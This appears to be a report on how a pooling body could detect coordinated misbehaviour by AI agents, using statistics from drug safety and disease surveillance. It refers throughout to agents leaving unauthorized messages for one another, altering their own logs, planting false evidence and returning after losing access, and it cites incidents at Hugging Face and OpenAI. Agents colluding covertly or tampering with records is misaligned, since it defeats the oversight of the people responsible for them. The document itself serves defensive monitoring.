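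Agents may be able to alter their own logs, so investigators should check those logs against records that someone else holds. If an agent's log shows 40 package requests and the host's server shows 400, the host's figure is more reliable because the agent could not edit it. A second record also protects against planted evidence, such as a rival company's hostname left where investigators will find it. For every identifier that links two reports, the pooling body should ask whose system recorded it and whether the agents could write to that system. If both records in a match could have been written by the agents, the case should stay at "suspected" until someone finds the identifier in a log the agents could not have altered.

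## Finding over-reported combinations: methods from drug safety

Reports that share no account name or hostname can still form a pattern, and drug regulators have searched for such patterns since thalidomide. Women took the drug for nausea during pregnancy, and it caused birth defects in about ten thousand children, according to *Adverse drug reactions (ADRS) reporting*. The link became widely known only in late 1961, after doctors in Germany and Australia separately noticed it. *A Qualitative Study of Stakeholders’ Views on Pharmacovigilance System, Policy, and Coordination* traces the international response back to a 1963 World Health Assembly resolution that called for countries to share information about side effects quickly. Ten countries began pooling their reports through the WHO in 1968, according to *WHODrug*. A center in Uppsala, Sweden, set up in 1978, now manages the shared database,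 VigiBase.

### Comparing reports with other reports

Regulators can't work out from reports what share of the people who take a drug suffer a particular reaction, because most reactions go unreported and the number of people taking the drug is uncertain. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in AI incident databases.

Drug safety analysts work around the missing denominator by comparing proportions within the database, a method called *disproportionality analysis*. If a reaction appears in 4% of the reports about one drug but in under 1% of the reports about all others, somebody should look at it. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) says that a few large organizations adopted the method for routine screening in the late 1990s.

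Suppose a pooling body holds 10,000 reports about AI agents. Of these, 500 name a model called M, 100 describe unauthorized contact between agents, and 20 do both.

| | Unauthorized contact | Other behavior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| Other models | 80 | 9,420 | 9,500 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Analysts commonly calculate one of three measures from such a table. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes all three and their usual thresholds.

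- The *proportional reporting ratio* divides the share of M's reports that describe contact by the share among other models: (20 ÷ 500) ÷ (80 ÷ 9,500) = 4.75.
- The *reporting odds ratio* does the same with odds: (20 ÷ 480) ÷ (80 ÷ 9,420) = 4.9. The two are close because contact is rare in both rows.
- The *information component* compares the 20 reports with the number expected if model and behavior were unrelated, which is 500 × 100 ÷ 10,000 = 5. It is the base-2 logarithm of observed over expected, here log₂(20 ÷ 5) = 2, so each extra point means twice as many reports as expected.

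Small counts can make all three misleading. If the expected number is 0.01 and one report arrives, the observed count is 100 times the expected one, but a single mistaken report could have produced it. Bayesian shrinkage starts from the assumption that nothing unusual is going on and moves away from it only as reports accumulate. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of diabetes drugs, applies shrinkage to the information component by adding half a report to both the observed and the expected count. The lone report then scores log₂(1.5 ÷ 0.51), or about 1.6, instead of 6.6. A hundred reports where one was expected would still score 6.1. Model M's score falls only from 2.0 to 1.9.

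One common rule is to flag a combination if its proportional reporting ratio is at least 2, it has three or more reports, and a standard test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation. Another is to flag it if the lower limit of the 95% interval for its information component is above zero. M meets both criteria, and its information component has a lower limit of 1.15. Cutroneo and colleagues call such a result a "signal of disproportionate reporting". Here it is called a *statistical signal*, to distinguish it from a weak signal.

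Some statistical signals will arise by chance. A body that screened 50 models for 40 kinds of behavior would test 2,000 combinations, and a rule that wrongly flagged one unrelated combination in 40 would produce 50 false leads. Shrinkage reduces the number of false leads, but Fusaroli and colleagues note that it does not formally control that number.

Under-reporting doesn't change the ratio if it affects every kind of report equally. If M's users sent in only a tenth as many reports of every kind, M's row would shrink to 2 and 48, and the ratio would still be 4.75, though two reports would be too few to trust. The ratio would also stay at 4.75 if M became twice as prone to every kind of misbehavior, because its row would double to 40 and 960. The ratio therefore can't show that a model is worse than its rivals on every kind of misbehavior. But a developer that withheld only the reports of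 contact would lower the ratio.

### Publicity and masking

Now suppose M stays the same, but a newspaper describes agents from several other companies leaving each other messages, and 200 people report the same behavior in models other than M.

| Measure for model M | Before the story | After 200 more reports |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reports of contact | 5 | 14.7 |
| Observed reports of contact | 20 | 20 |
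| Proportional reporting ratio | 4.75 | 1.4 |
| Reporting odds ratio (lower limit) | 4.9 (3.0) | 1.4 (0.9) |
| Shrunken information component (lower limit) | 1.9 (1.15) | 0.4 (−0.3) |

M no longer meets either rule. This effect is called *masking*, and it happens when many reports about some drugs or models raise the expected count for all the rest. Fusaroli and colleagues give a real case from VigiBase. The antidepressant venlafaxine appears unusually often in reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, but a routine analysis would not have flagged it until 2010. Statins, which are cholesterol drugs known to cause the condition, account for 43% of all reports of it. With the statin reports removed, venlafaxine stands out by 2003.

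Publicity about M itself would have the opposite effect. If the 200 new reports had named M, its proportional reporting ratio would have jumped to about 37. Something similar happened after a fraudulent paper, since retracted, linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. Up to 1998, VigiBase held one report of autism with the vaccine. In 1999 there were 42, when 0.4 were expected, and autism also began to look over-reported with other vaccines.

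These are cases of stimulated reporting, which television seems especially likely to cause. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) tracked reports about venlafaxine in New Zealand, where the government had moved 45,000 patients to a generic version. Reports averaged 6 a month before any coverage, 25.5 a month during a run of newspaper stories, and 79 a month during coverage on the main television news. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the bulletins mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month to 24. Reports of dizziness, which they did not mention, also rose, from 0.2 to 7. Some of these patients may really have felt worse because they expected to. Someone who has just read about scheming AI agents can likewise mistake an ordinary software fault for scheming.

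Official warnings may affect reporting much less than news coverage does. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated reporting*, looked at 100 drugs and found that reports rose by at least 1% after 21 real FDA alerts, and after 25 sham alerts used for comparison. They concluded that alerts do not significantly affect most modern reporting to the FDA. This is compatible with the finding on news coverage, since an agency notice reaches fewer patients than the news. A pooling body could probably send technical warnings to its members without distorting its own statistics, but it should expect distortion after a major news story.

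Analysts can correct for masking by repeating the calculation without the reports that cause it. In the invented example, this restores the ratio of 4.75 if they can tell which 200 reports to remove. A question on the form asking whether a news story prompted the report would help. Analysts could also compare the ratio before and after the date of the story, which Fusaroli and colleagues recommend when publicity is a likely explanation.

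Software can also search for the combinations that cause masking. *Outlier removal to uncover patterns in adverse drug reaction surveillance* (2013) describes an algorithm that removes combinations with extreme numbers of reports and runs a second analysis alongside the original. For some serious reactions, including rhabdomyolysis and heart attacks, this produced 25–50% more statistical signals and revealed them one to two years sooner. Over the whole database, the gain was only 3%. Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses*, also found that significant masking is rare in large databases and mostly affects events that are seldom reported. Unauthorized contact between agents would be a seldom-reported event in a small database, so this finding is only mildly reassuring. An outlier search would also work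 better if the 200 reports all named one model than if they were spread over thirty.

A more direct check uses *negative controls*, which are drugs that analysts have good reason to think do not cause the reaction. Their odds ratios should center on 1. In *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, a study of bone death in FDA reports, the median for 34 such drugs was 0.16, which revealed severe masking. Removing the 571,815 reports about three groups of drugs that accounted for most of the bone-death cases raised the median only to 0.44. A pooling body could pick some models that cannot contact other agents and check whether their ratios for other kinds of misbehavior drop after a big story. If the ratios drop together, a change in the reports is a more likely cause than a change in the models.

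However, a body that removed every report that followed a news story would lose some of its best evidence, including the results of look-backs like Anthropic's after the Hugging Face disclosure, which are also a form of stimulated reporting. It can run the analysis both with and without these reports.

### Why a high ratio does not establish a cause

The 20 reports about M could have an innocent explanation that the table doesn't show. Suppose customers mostly use M for jobs in which many agents share a workspace, where contact is more common whatever the model. Dividing the same 10,000 reports by type of job might give this:

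| Type of job | All reports | Naming M | Describing contact | Both, expected | Both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared workspace | 1,000 | 400 | 48 | 19.2 | 19 |
| Other | 9,000 | 100 | 52 | 0.6 | 1 |

Within each type of job, M has about as many contact reports as expected. The totals are the same as before, but the ratio of 4.75 now reflects how people use M, and another model in the same jobs would probably have a similar ratio. In a real example, VigiBase has 167 reports of insulin with ischemic stroke, against 114 expected. But people take insulin for diabetes, which itself raises the risk of stroke. Among reports that mention diabetes, only 81 involve insulin and ischemic stroke, against 166 expected.

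Sometimes the database records the reason for using a drug as if it were a side effect. Lanadelumab treats hereditary angioedema, an inherited swelling disorder, and VigiBase has 1,707 reports of the drug with that disorder, where 0.6 would be expected. The AI equivalent would be reports from a test in which agents are instructed to hack. These would give the tested model a very high ratio for hacking. Analysts would need to know the task to discount such reports, and would then need to check that the agents had stayed within it, which OpenAI's staff did not establish on June 27.

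Reports may also depend on one another. The cancer drug docetaxel appears with anhedonia, an inability to feel pleasure, in 886 reports, when 101 were expected. Fusaroli and colleagues found that 95% of these reports listed the same seven complaints, a combination that occurs only six other times in VigiBase, and concluded that a single lawsuit had probably generated them. Without that cluster there were 67 reports, fewer than expected. A monitoring product that automatically filed the same report for each of its customers would inflate the count in a similar way.

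A low ratio doesn't rule out a link between a drug and a reaction. The asthma drug montelukast has 31 reports of sensitivity to light, slightly fewer than the 37 expected. The Uppsala center nevertheless identified a possible link in 2009 from 16 detailed reports. In four of them, the problem went away when the patient stopped taking the drug, and in two of those four it came back when the patient started again. Such details let an analyst assess an individual case, but no ratio takes them into account.

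In drug safety, a statistical signal starts a review. An assessor reads the underlying reports, checks whether the reaction is already known, and considers other causes before anyone changes a warning label. Researchers outside the agencies often skip these steps. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 100 published analyses, many of which overstated the evidence for a causal link or used the ratios to compare the safety of drugs. Saying that "Model M is almost five times as likely to collude" would be the same error, because the ratio of 4.75 is calculated from the reports people sent, not from how often M's agents make contact.

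### How early the screening finds real problems

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has tested whether this screening would have beaten its ordinary methods. Its study, *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), listed the side effects added to the official product information of 191 products between September 2003 and March 2007. Of these, 405 were medically important. The researchers then applied a rule based on the proportional reporting ratio to the European database as it stood at the time.

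The rule flagged 217 of the 405 reactions (54%) an average of 2.45 years before regulators found them by other means. It flagged another 79 (20%) late and missed 109 (27%) during the study period. The screening also produced 1,561 statistical signals that needed assessment, about 7.2 for every reaction it caught early. This ratio measures workload and is not quite a false-positive rate, because a flagged combination may be real even if flagging it didn't lead to an earlier discovery. A review found a clear reason for most of the late and missed detections, but 77 remained unexplained.

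This is a good result for a method that takes little effort to run, and EMA concluded that it should supplement the older methods, not replace them. The test was favorable to the method, though, because it counted reactions that regulators eventually accepted. Cutroneo and colleagues point out that product information includes some reactions as a precaution, without good evidence that the drug causes them. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* adds that people report established reactions differently from emerging ones, so success with established reactions may not carry over to emerging ones. EMA partly avoided that problem by crediting the method only when it flagged a reaction before regulators did.

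The European research project PROTECT found that analysts can choose among the three measures mainly by convenience, as *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* reports. The threshold matters more, because it determines how early a problem appears and how many false leads the staff must read. PROTECT also found that examining each age group and country separately worked better than combining them into one adjusted figure. A pooling body could likewise examine each type of job or reporter separately, as long as the groups don't become too small.

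### Applying the method to AI agents

The same arithmetic works for AI incident reports, and a body with a few thousand of them could run it on a laptop. The body could pair behavior with a field other than the model, since victims often do not know which model they are dealing with. The package host in the invoice case, for example, would leave the model field blank but could name the cloud provider whose addresses the requests came from. The body could then check whether any provider appears unusually often with any kind of behavior.

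Model versions are a harder problem because a developer may replace a model within months or change its instructions overnight, whereas a drug keeps the same formula for decades. Suppose M's 500 reports came from five successive versions, with 100 reports and 4 contact reports each. Every version would still have four times the expected number of contact reports, but the lower limit of its information component would be −0.18, so the rule based on that limit would flag none of them. The looser rule based on the proportional reporting ratio would still flag all five. Merging the versions restores the larger counts but would hide a fault that only one version had. The practical solution is to analyze the versions both separately and together.

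Drug safety analysts have the same difficulty with reactions, and they use a shared medical dictionary that arranges terms from narrow to broad. Fusaroli and colleagues show that the right level varies. For the cancer therapy tisagenlecleucel, the single term "respiratory tract infection" shows no clear excess, with 3 reports against 2 expected, while the group of related terms has 109 against 83 expected. For the psoriasis drug efalizumab, the broad category of nerve damage shows no clear excess, but the narrow term for one rare type has 10 reports against 2 expected. There is no settled dictionary for AI misbehavior. One organization may file a note left for another agent under "unauthorized contact", another under "spam", and a third under "misuse of storage", which would divide one pattern among three categories. This is another reason to keep each sender's own description, so that analysts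 can re-sort old reports when the categories change.

Some standard cleaning steps could also do harm. Drug safety analysts remove clusters of nearly identical reports because they are not independent. With coordinated agents, an odd combination of details that recurs in dozens of reports may be what the body is looking for. The body should have a person read such clusters before leaving them out of the ratios.

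Experience with AI data so far suggests that statistical methods will need a lot of human judgment. Abraham and colleagues tried a set of statistical models on self-driving cars, which have unusually good records because California requires companies testing them to report collisions and miles driven. But the AI Incident Database had only 75 relevant incidents in more than ten years, with none in 57% of months, and reports arrived an average of 170 days late. The researchers judged the models inadequate on their own and recommended that expert panels use them as one source among several.

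The most serious limit is that a coordinated action may happen only once. Screening alerted EMA to drug risks more than two years sooner than it would otherwise have found them, and the warnings were still useful because patients were still taking the drugs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, however, were inside its systems for only a few days. Disproportionality analysis is better suited to lasting tendencies, such as a model repeatedly looking for ways to leave messages. A pooling body could use it to decide which models to watch more closely before the next action starts.

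This method would not have found the coordinated misbehavior in the invoice case. The freight company's report would go under unexplained accounts, the package host's under failed requests and the library's under spam links. Each combination would have only one report, below the usual minimum of three. The table also has no column for timing, so it would not show that all three incidents happened within a few days.

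## Finding clusters in time and place: methods from disease surveillance

Health departments rely on when and where cases occur, because an outbreak usually appears as more cases than expected in one area within a few days. They often start monitoring before anyone is diagnosed. In *syndromic surveillance*, they count symptoms seen in emergency rooms, calls to nurse hotlines, school absences or sales of diarrhea medicine, and look for a rise above the usual level.

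The practice spread after someone mailed anthrax spores to US news offices and senators in 2001. *From Fax to Secure File Transfer Protocol*, a history of the English system, links the practice's rise in the United States to fear of further attacks. Inhaled anthrax starts with vague, flu-like symptoms, so a jump in such complaints might reveal an attack before a laboratory identified the bacterium. *Syndromic Surveillance and Bioterrorism-related Epidemics* (Buehler, Berkelman and colleagues, 2003) cites a CDC estimate that about 100 places in the United States had such a system by May 2003.

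A pooling body could count odd agent behavior in the same way, before anyone knows its cause. It could count requests for nonexistent packages, accounts that nobody remembers creating, or bursts of new short links like the one during the Hugging Face attack. It could do this without an identifier linking the events, but it would need to know how often they usually occur.

### Adding up small excesses

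The simplest rule raises an alarm when one week's count reaches a fixed limit, often three standard deviations above the average. It works for sudden jumps but is slow to pick up a modest rise that continues for weeks. The *cumulative sum*, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control, carries each week's excess forward:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + (*x*ₜ − *μ*) ÷ *σ* − *k*)

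Here *x*ₜ is this week's count, *μ* the usual average and *σ* the standard deviation. The allowance *k* is a small amount subtracted every week so that ordinary fluctuations do not build up. The sum never falls below zero, so quiet weeks cannot offset a later rise.

Suppose a pooling body usually receives 4 reports of unexplained accounts a week, with a standard deviation of 2. It sets the allowance at 0.5 and raises an alarm when the sum reaches 4.

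| Week | Reports | Standard deviations above average | Less the allowance | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | **4.0** |

The alarm comes in week five. The three-standard-deviation rule would need 10 reports in a single week, so it would never have gone off.

If reports arrive independently, the cumulative sum in this example gives a false alarm about every 170 weeks, compared with about every 120 for the 10-report rule. If the true average rises from 4 to 6 reports a week, the sum takes about 8 weeks to detect the change and the 10-report rule takes about 12. The body should still run both, because a one-week burst of 12 reports would trigger the 10-report rule at once but raise the sum only to 3.5, which is too low for an alarm.

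Neither rule can be faster than the body's counting interval. Weekly totals would have been useless during the Hugging Face attack, which lasted a few days. Hourly counts are practical for a link shortener with heavy traffic, but not for a pooling body that receives a few reports a week.

### Estimating the usual level

Many diseases are seasonal, so an average over the whole year makes a poor baseline. European public health institutes commonly use the Farrington method, which Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle (2014) explain in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R*. The method fits a model to counts from the same time of year in earlier years, allowing for a long-term trend and for more variation than chance alone would produce. It gives less weight to past outbreaks, which would otherwise make a new one look normal. It calculates an upper limit for the current week and raises an alarm if the count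 exceeds it. An improved version uses more of the history but leaves out the latest 26 weeks, in case an outbreak has already begun. On German salmonella data from 2011, it raised fewer alarms than the original and still detected that summer's outbreak.

No pooling body has several years of reports about AI agents, and the models change within months. A simpler CDC method compares each count with a limit based on the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven, so a week of daily data is enough to start. However, a large outbreak raises the limit for the days that follow, which can hide a smaller one. If a group of agents returned within days of losing access, as OpenAI's did in July, its earlier activity could hide its return.

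A reliable baseline also depends on knowing how hard people are looking. Salmon and colleagues describe a rise in German reports of campylobacter, a gut infection, during a 2011 outbreak of a different bacterium. Worried doctors had probably tested more patients. The reporting system did not record how many tests they did, so analysts could not correct for the change directly. A pooling body would have the same problem after a news story about agents unless its members also reported how many logs they had checked.

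### Scanning for a cluster

A total can look normal while one neighborhood has far too many cases. Checking every neighborhood separately would produce a flood of false alarms, and nobody knows in advance how large an outbreak will be or how long it will last. A *scan statistic* searches all the possibilities and corrects for the size of the search. Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues (2005), in *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection*, developed a version that needs only the cases, with no figures for the underlying population. For reports about agents, it would work like this:

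1. For each place and day, multiply the place's share of all reports by the number of reports that day. This gives the expected count.
2. List every candidate cluster, meaning a group of neighboring places over the last one to seven days, and add up its observed and expected reports.
3. Score each candidate that has more reports than expected. With *C* reports in all, *c* observed in the candidate and *μ* expected there, the score is (*c* ÷ *μ*)^*c* × ((*C* − *c*) ÷ (*C* − *μ*))^(*C* − *c*).
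4. Keep the candidate with the highest score.
5. Shuffle the dates among the reports at random, leaving the places alone, and repeat the whole search. Do this 999 times.
6. Rank the real score among the shuffled ones.

Suppose the body has 300 reports from the past 30 days. Customers of one supplier sent 30 of them, and 20 of the 300 arrived in the last two days. The expected number from that supplier's customers in those two days is 30 ÷ 300 × 20 = 2. If 8 arrived, the score is 4⁸ × (292 ÷ 298)²⁹², or about 173. If that score ranked 20th among the 1,000 scores, chance would produce a score at least as high on 2% of days, or about once every 50 days. The comparison is fair because every shuffled set went through the same search.

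For people, "place" means a home address or a hospital. For AI agents, it could have several meanings.

| "Place" | What a cluster there might reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Agents moving among one vendor's customers | A faulty product update would look the same |
| Shared repository | Agents leaving files or messages for one another | Often only the repository's operator has the logs |
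| Cloud region | Activity launched from one group of machines | Many innocent customers use the same region, and agents can move |
| Model version | A new tendency in one release | Victims often don't know the model |

Suppliers and repositories have no natural positions on a map, so an analyst cannot draw a circle around neighboring ones. *Maximum linkage space-time permutation scan statistics for disease outbreak detection* (Costa and Kulldorff, 2014) builds clusters from linked areas instead of circles. A pooling body could link organizations that share a supplier, a repository or a cloud region, then search for clusters of linked organizations.

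Because the method compares each place with its own usual share, a news story that doubled reports everywhere would not create a cluster. For the same reason, it would miss agents that appeared everywhere at once. The body would need a cumulative sum of all reports to find those.

The scan is also sensitive to gaps in the data. When New York City's health department first tried it, several highly significant alarms came from hospitals that had sent incomplete records. If a large member of a pooling body stopped reporting for two days, every other member's share of the total would rise.

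### False alarms from many streams

A pooling body might track 50 kinds of behavior at 20 suppliers, which makes 1,000 streams of counts. If it tests each stream daily with a rule that goes off by chance 1% of the time, it will average 10 false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance* (Jackson, Baer and colleagues, 2007) compared six methods at the same 1% rate, so the rate is not unusually loose.

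The body can demand stronger evidence, but then it has to wait longer. The table assumes that each stream's daily counts follow a bell curve and that one stream has risen by 2 or 4 standard deviations.

| Alarm rule for each stream | False alarms a day, all streams | Average wait, rise of 2 | Average wait, rise of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day above the 1% limit | 10 | 2.7 days | 1 day |
| Two days in a row above the 1% limit | 0.1 | 10 days | 2.2 days |
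| One day above a 0.001% limit | 0.01 | 85 days | 2.5 days |

The last row divides the 1% rate by the number of streams, a standard correction for multiple tests. This correction has little effect on detecting a large rise, but it makes a modest rise almost impossible to catch in time. Analysts can instead limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. If they accept a rate of 20%, a single unusual stream must still pass a 0.02% threshold, but if 30 streams rise together, each needs to pass only a 0.6% threshold. This helps detect coordinated activity that affects many streams, but helps little when the activity is confined to one.

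The same trade-off appeared in a simulation study. In *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak*, Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues (2006) simulated 3,000 anthrax releases around Norfolk, Virginia, and added the simulated patients to real records of doctor visits. Routine blood tests identified the first case about four days after the release. A cumulative sum of visit counts, set to give one false alarm every 10 days, detected the outbreak before blood tests did in 51–59% of the simulations, and the average gain was about a day. When the researchers cut false alarms to one every 40 days, the method was faster in only 19–28% of the simulations, and the average gain fell to about 8 hours. Some health departments wait a day for a second alarm before they act, which could eliminate that gain.

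### How real systems have performed

Evaluations of New York's system have been mixed. Kulldorff's team ran the scan statistic on a year of emergency room visits for diarrhea, using only the data that would have been available each day. For February 9, 2002, the scan flagged an area of the southern Bronx and northern Manhattan with 63 cases in two days, when about 35 were expected. A citywide rise, probably due to rotavirus, began the next day. The team analyzed the visits both by hospital and by home address, with a threshold at which chance should produce one alarm a year in each analysis. The scan raised six alarms by hospital and two by home address, most of them just before or during citywide outbreaks.

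In *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, Balter, Weiss and colleagues examined whether the city's alarms had led investigators to smaller outbreaks. From November 2001 to August 2004, the system raised 236 alarms for vomiting or diarrhea. During that time, the health department learned by other means of 49 outbreaks that each affected more than ten people, and the system detected none of them. In 36 of those outbreaks, few or no patients had gone to an emergency room. None of the 138 alarms about a particular neighborhood or hospital led investigators to an outbreak.

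One of the missed outbreaks made 150 children ill at a school. The hospital that treated 65 of them did not take part in the system, so the researchers reran the analysis with its data added. The school's zip code then had six diarrhea cases when 0.2 were expected, but staff would probably have ignored the cluster because many harmless alarms involved more excess cases. The system also weakened the evidence by counting vomiting and diarrhea separately. Adding more age groups and combinations of symptoms would have made this outbreak clearer, but it would also have produced 296 more alarms a year. Inconsistent labels for agents' behavior would similarly weaken a pooling body's evidence by splitting related incidents across categories.

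Results elsewhere are just as mixed. A system in the review *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks* raised two alarms for measles-like illness, 54 and 11 days before the first officially notified case, with a sensitivity of 91%. Mutawalli, Dyda and colleagues (2026) report in *Syndromic surveillance systems to detect outbreaks of gastroenteritis in high-income countries* that pharmacy sales in France revealed seasonal epidemics 2.25 weeks before doctors' reports, with no false alarms. A Canadian study in the same review found no clear relation between sales and outbreaks. Most of the studies report no public health response, so an earlier alarm may not have prevented any illness.

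The systems do better in simulations than in practice. *The effectiveness of syndromic surveillance for the early detection of waterborne outbreaks* (Hyllestad, Amato and colleagues, 2021) reports sensitivities below 50% in studies of real outbreaks and generally above 70% in simulated ones. The systems also catch larger outbreaks more often. *Epidemic surveillance in a low resource setting* reports that the Solomon Islands' national system used a rule that caught 12% of outbreaks that caused a small increase in patients and 41% of those that caused a very large one.

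The predictive value of an alarm, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on what evaluators count as correct. Yemen's electronic system sent 2,075 alerts in 2013. *Assessment of electronic disease early warning system for improved disease surveillance* gives a predictive value of 75%, because staff verified 1,561 as true. But they confirmed only six outbreaks, about one for every 350 alerts. In rural China, *A cost-effectiveness analysis of three components of a syndromic surveillance system* reports five confirmed outbreaks among 40 alarms. A pooling body that published a predictive value would need to state whether "correct" meant that the reports were accurate or that misbehavior had actually occurred.

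### When one good report is better

People have found many outbreaks by noticing something odd, without using statistics. *Biosurveillance* recounts how doctors and laboratory staff identified both the West Nile virus in New York in 1999 and the anthrax attack of 2001. *Planning against Biological Terrorism* (Ashford, Kaiser and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 1,099 outbreaks that CDC officers investigated between 1988 and 1999. Health professionals first reported 36% of them, health departments 30%, and existing surveillance systems 5%. Most syndromic surveillance systems did not exist yet, so the 5% does not measure how well they work, but the review shows how much detection depended on individual reports.

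The anthrax attack was easier to detect through doctors' diagnoses than through counts of patients. Buehler and colleagues studied the 11 people who developed the inhaled form, who were too few and too scattered for any count to reveal. In eight of them, a routine culture of blood or spinal fluid pointed to anthrax within about a day. Doctors had ordered these tests for severely ill patients whether or not they suspected anthrax. Buehler's team concludes that counts are more likely to reveal an outbreak before doctors diagnose it when the early symptoms are vague and long-lasting, many people fall ill within a short time, and routine tests would not identify the cause.

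Counting was better suited to the 1999 outbreak of Legionnaires' disease in the Netherlands. *ICARES* reports that nobody recognized the outbreak until 14 days after the first patient entered a hospital, when another 70 patients were in hospitals around the country. A national count might have shown the rise sooner than any single hospital could.

For AI agents, counting is most useful when each event is too ordinary to attract attention, many organizations see a few, and the activity lasts longer than the counting interval. An example would be thousands of slightly unusual package requests spread over hundreds of hosts. A single report is better when the events are few but distinctive. At OpenAI, one team's sighting of the agents' notes around May 26 justified an investigation, although a count of one would not have raised an alarm. The three reports in the invoice case would also be lost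 in an ordinary week's totals, but a routine text search for "invsync-k7" would connect them. This search is the closest equivalent to the blood culture, because it can find a link that nobody suspected.

After an alarm based on counts, someone still has to obtain the details, which may not last. After a citywide alarm in New York in February 2004, the health department sent clinics kits to collect samples from 20 children. Ten of the children returned samples, and the results, which pointed to norovirus, arrived more than five weeks after the alarm. In the invoice case, the package host would have deleted its logs within that time, so a pooling body's request to keep records has to go out on the day of the alarm, before anyone decides whether the cluster is real.

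## Telling coordination from a shared cause

A cluster of similar reports can be far too large to be chance even if no agents cooperated. Copies of the same model fail in similar ways when they do similar work. If a new version tends to save stray notes, dozens of organizations will find them in the same week, and their reports will look much like reports of agents leaving one another messages. A pooling body has to estimate how much similarity a shared cause would produce on its own, then look for evidence that a shared cause would not explain.

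### What forty similar reports are worth

Stouffer's method, a standard way to combine weak results, adds the observers' scores and divides the sum by the square root of the number of observers. Suppose 40 organizations each see activity one standard deviation above normal, a level each would ignore on its own. The combined score is 40 ÷ √40, or 6.3, and chance would produce a score that high about once in 8 billion tries.

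Like the earlier calculation with 100 organizations, this one assumes independent observers. If the organizations' scores rise and fall together even in ordinary weeks, with a correlation of *ρ* between every pair, the divisor is larger:

combined score = sum of scores ÷ √(*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is √196, or 14, and the score drops to 2.9.

| Correlation between each pair | Combined score | Chance of a score this high | Equivalent number of independent observers |
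|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 1 in 8 billion | 40 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 1 in 470 | 8.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1 in 17 | 2.4 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1 in 9 | 1.4 |

The last column is *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*), which cannot exceed 1 ÷ *ρ*. With a correlation of 0.1, even a million organizations provide no more evidence than ten independent ones.

The two higher correlations in the table come from an experiment in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026). Ten copies of a small open model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.70, so the ten were worth 1.4 independent forecasters, and using 40 copies hardly changed that. Between models from four different families, the correlation was 0.40. Much of the similarity came from training on preferred answers, which raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80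 in one 8-billion-parameter model. These figures describe errors in answering questions, and the correlation between organizations' suspicion scores could be much lower. A pooling body would have to estimate that correlation from its members' scores in ordinary weeks.

Larger models from different companies also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Part of that agreement comes from defining error as the forecast minus the outcome. Under that definition, two forecasters who answered 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* found that excess agreement can virtually disappear under a different baseline, so a pooling body should state its baseline and check whether its conclusion holds under another reasonable one.

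Ignoring the correlation leads to far more false alarms than expected. A body that raised an alarm whenever the uncorrected score of its 40 members passed 3 would expect a false alarm about once every 740 weeks. With a correlation of 0.1, it would get one about every 11 weeks. Geneticists have the same problem when they combine tests of neighboring stretches of DNA. Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022), in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*, explain that methods assuming independence usually give too many false positives. Even a rough correction helps. *Accuracy Evaluation of the Unified P-Value from Combining Correlated P-Values* suggests that ignoring correlation can distort the result more than the approximations used to correct for it.

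Members would not have to share their logs for this calculation. *Federated epidemic surveillance* (Lyu, Rosenfeld and Wilder, 2025) tested a system in which each hospital or county keeps its counts private and sends only the result of a statistical test. On COVID data from 769 hospitals and 427 counties, combining these results often worked nearly as well as analyzing the full counts. A pooling body would also need each member's past scores, because it cannot estimate correlations from a single week's scores.

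### When only a few organizations are affected

Averaging dilutes a signal that reaches only a few organizations. Suppose a coordinated action raises the scores of 15 organizations out of 1,000 by three standard deviations each. Stouffer's score is only 1.4 on average (45 ÷ √1,000), and a score at least that high would occur by chance about one week in 13.

*Higher criticism* instead counts how many organizations pass a strict cut-off and compares that with the number chance would supply. The statistician John Tukey, who named it, told a story about a young scientist who runs 250 tests and is excited to find 11 significant at the 5% level. Chance alone should produce 12.5. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, describe a version that tries many cut-offs and keeps the highest score:

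score = √*N* × (share that passes − *α*) ÷ √(*α*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the share that would pass by chance. Tukey's scientist scores −0.43. The 1,000 organizations do much better:

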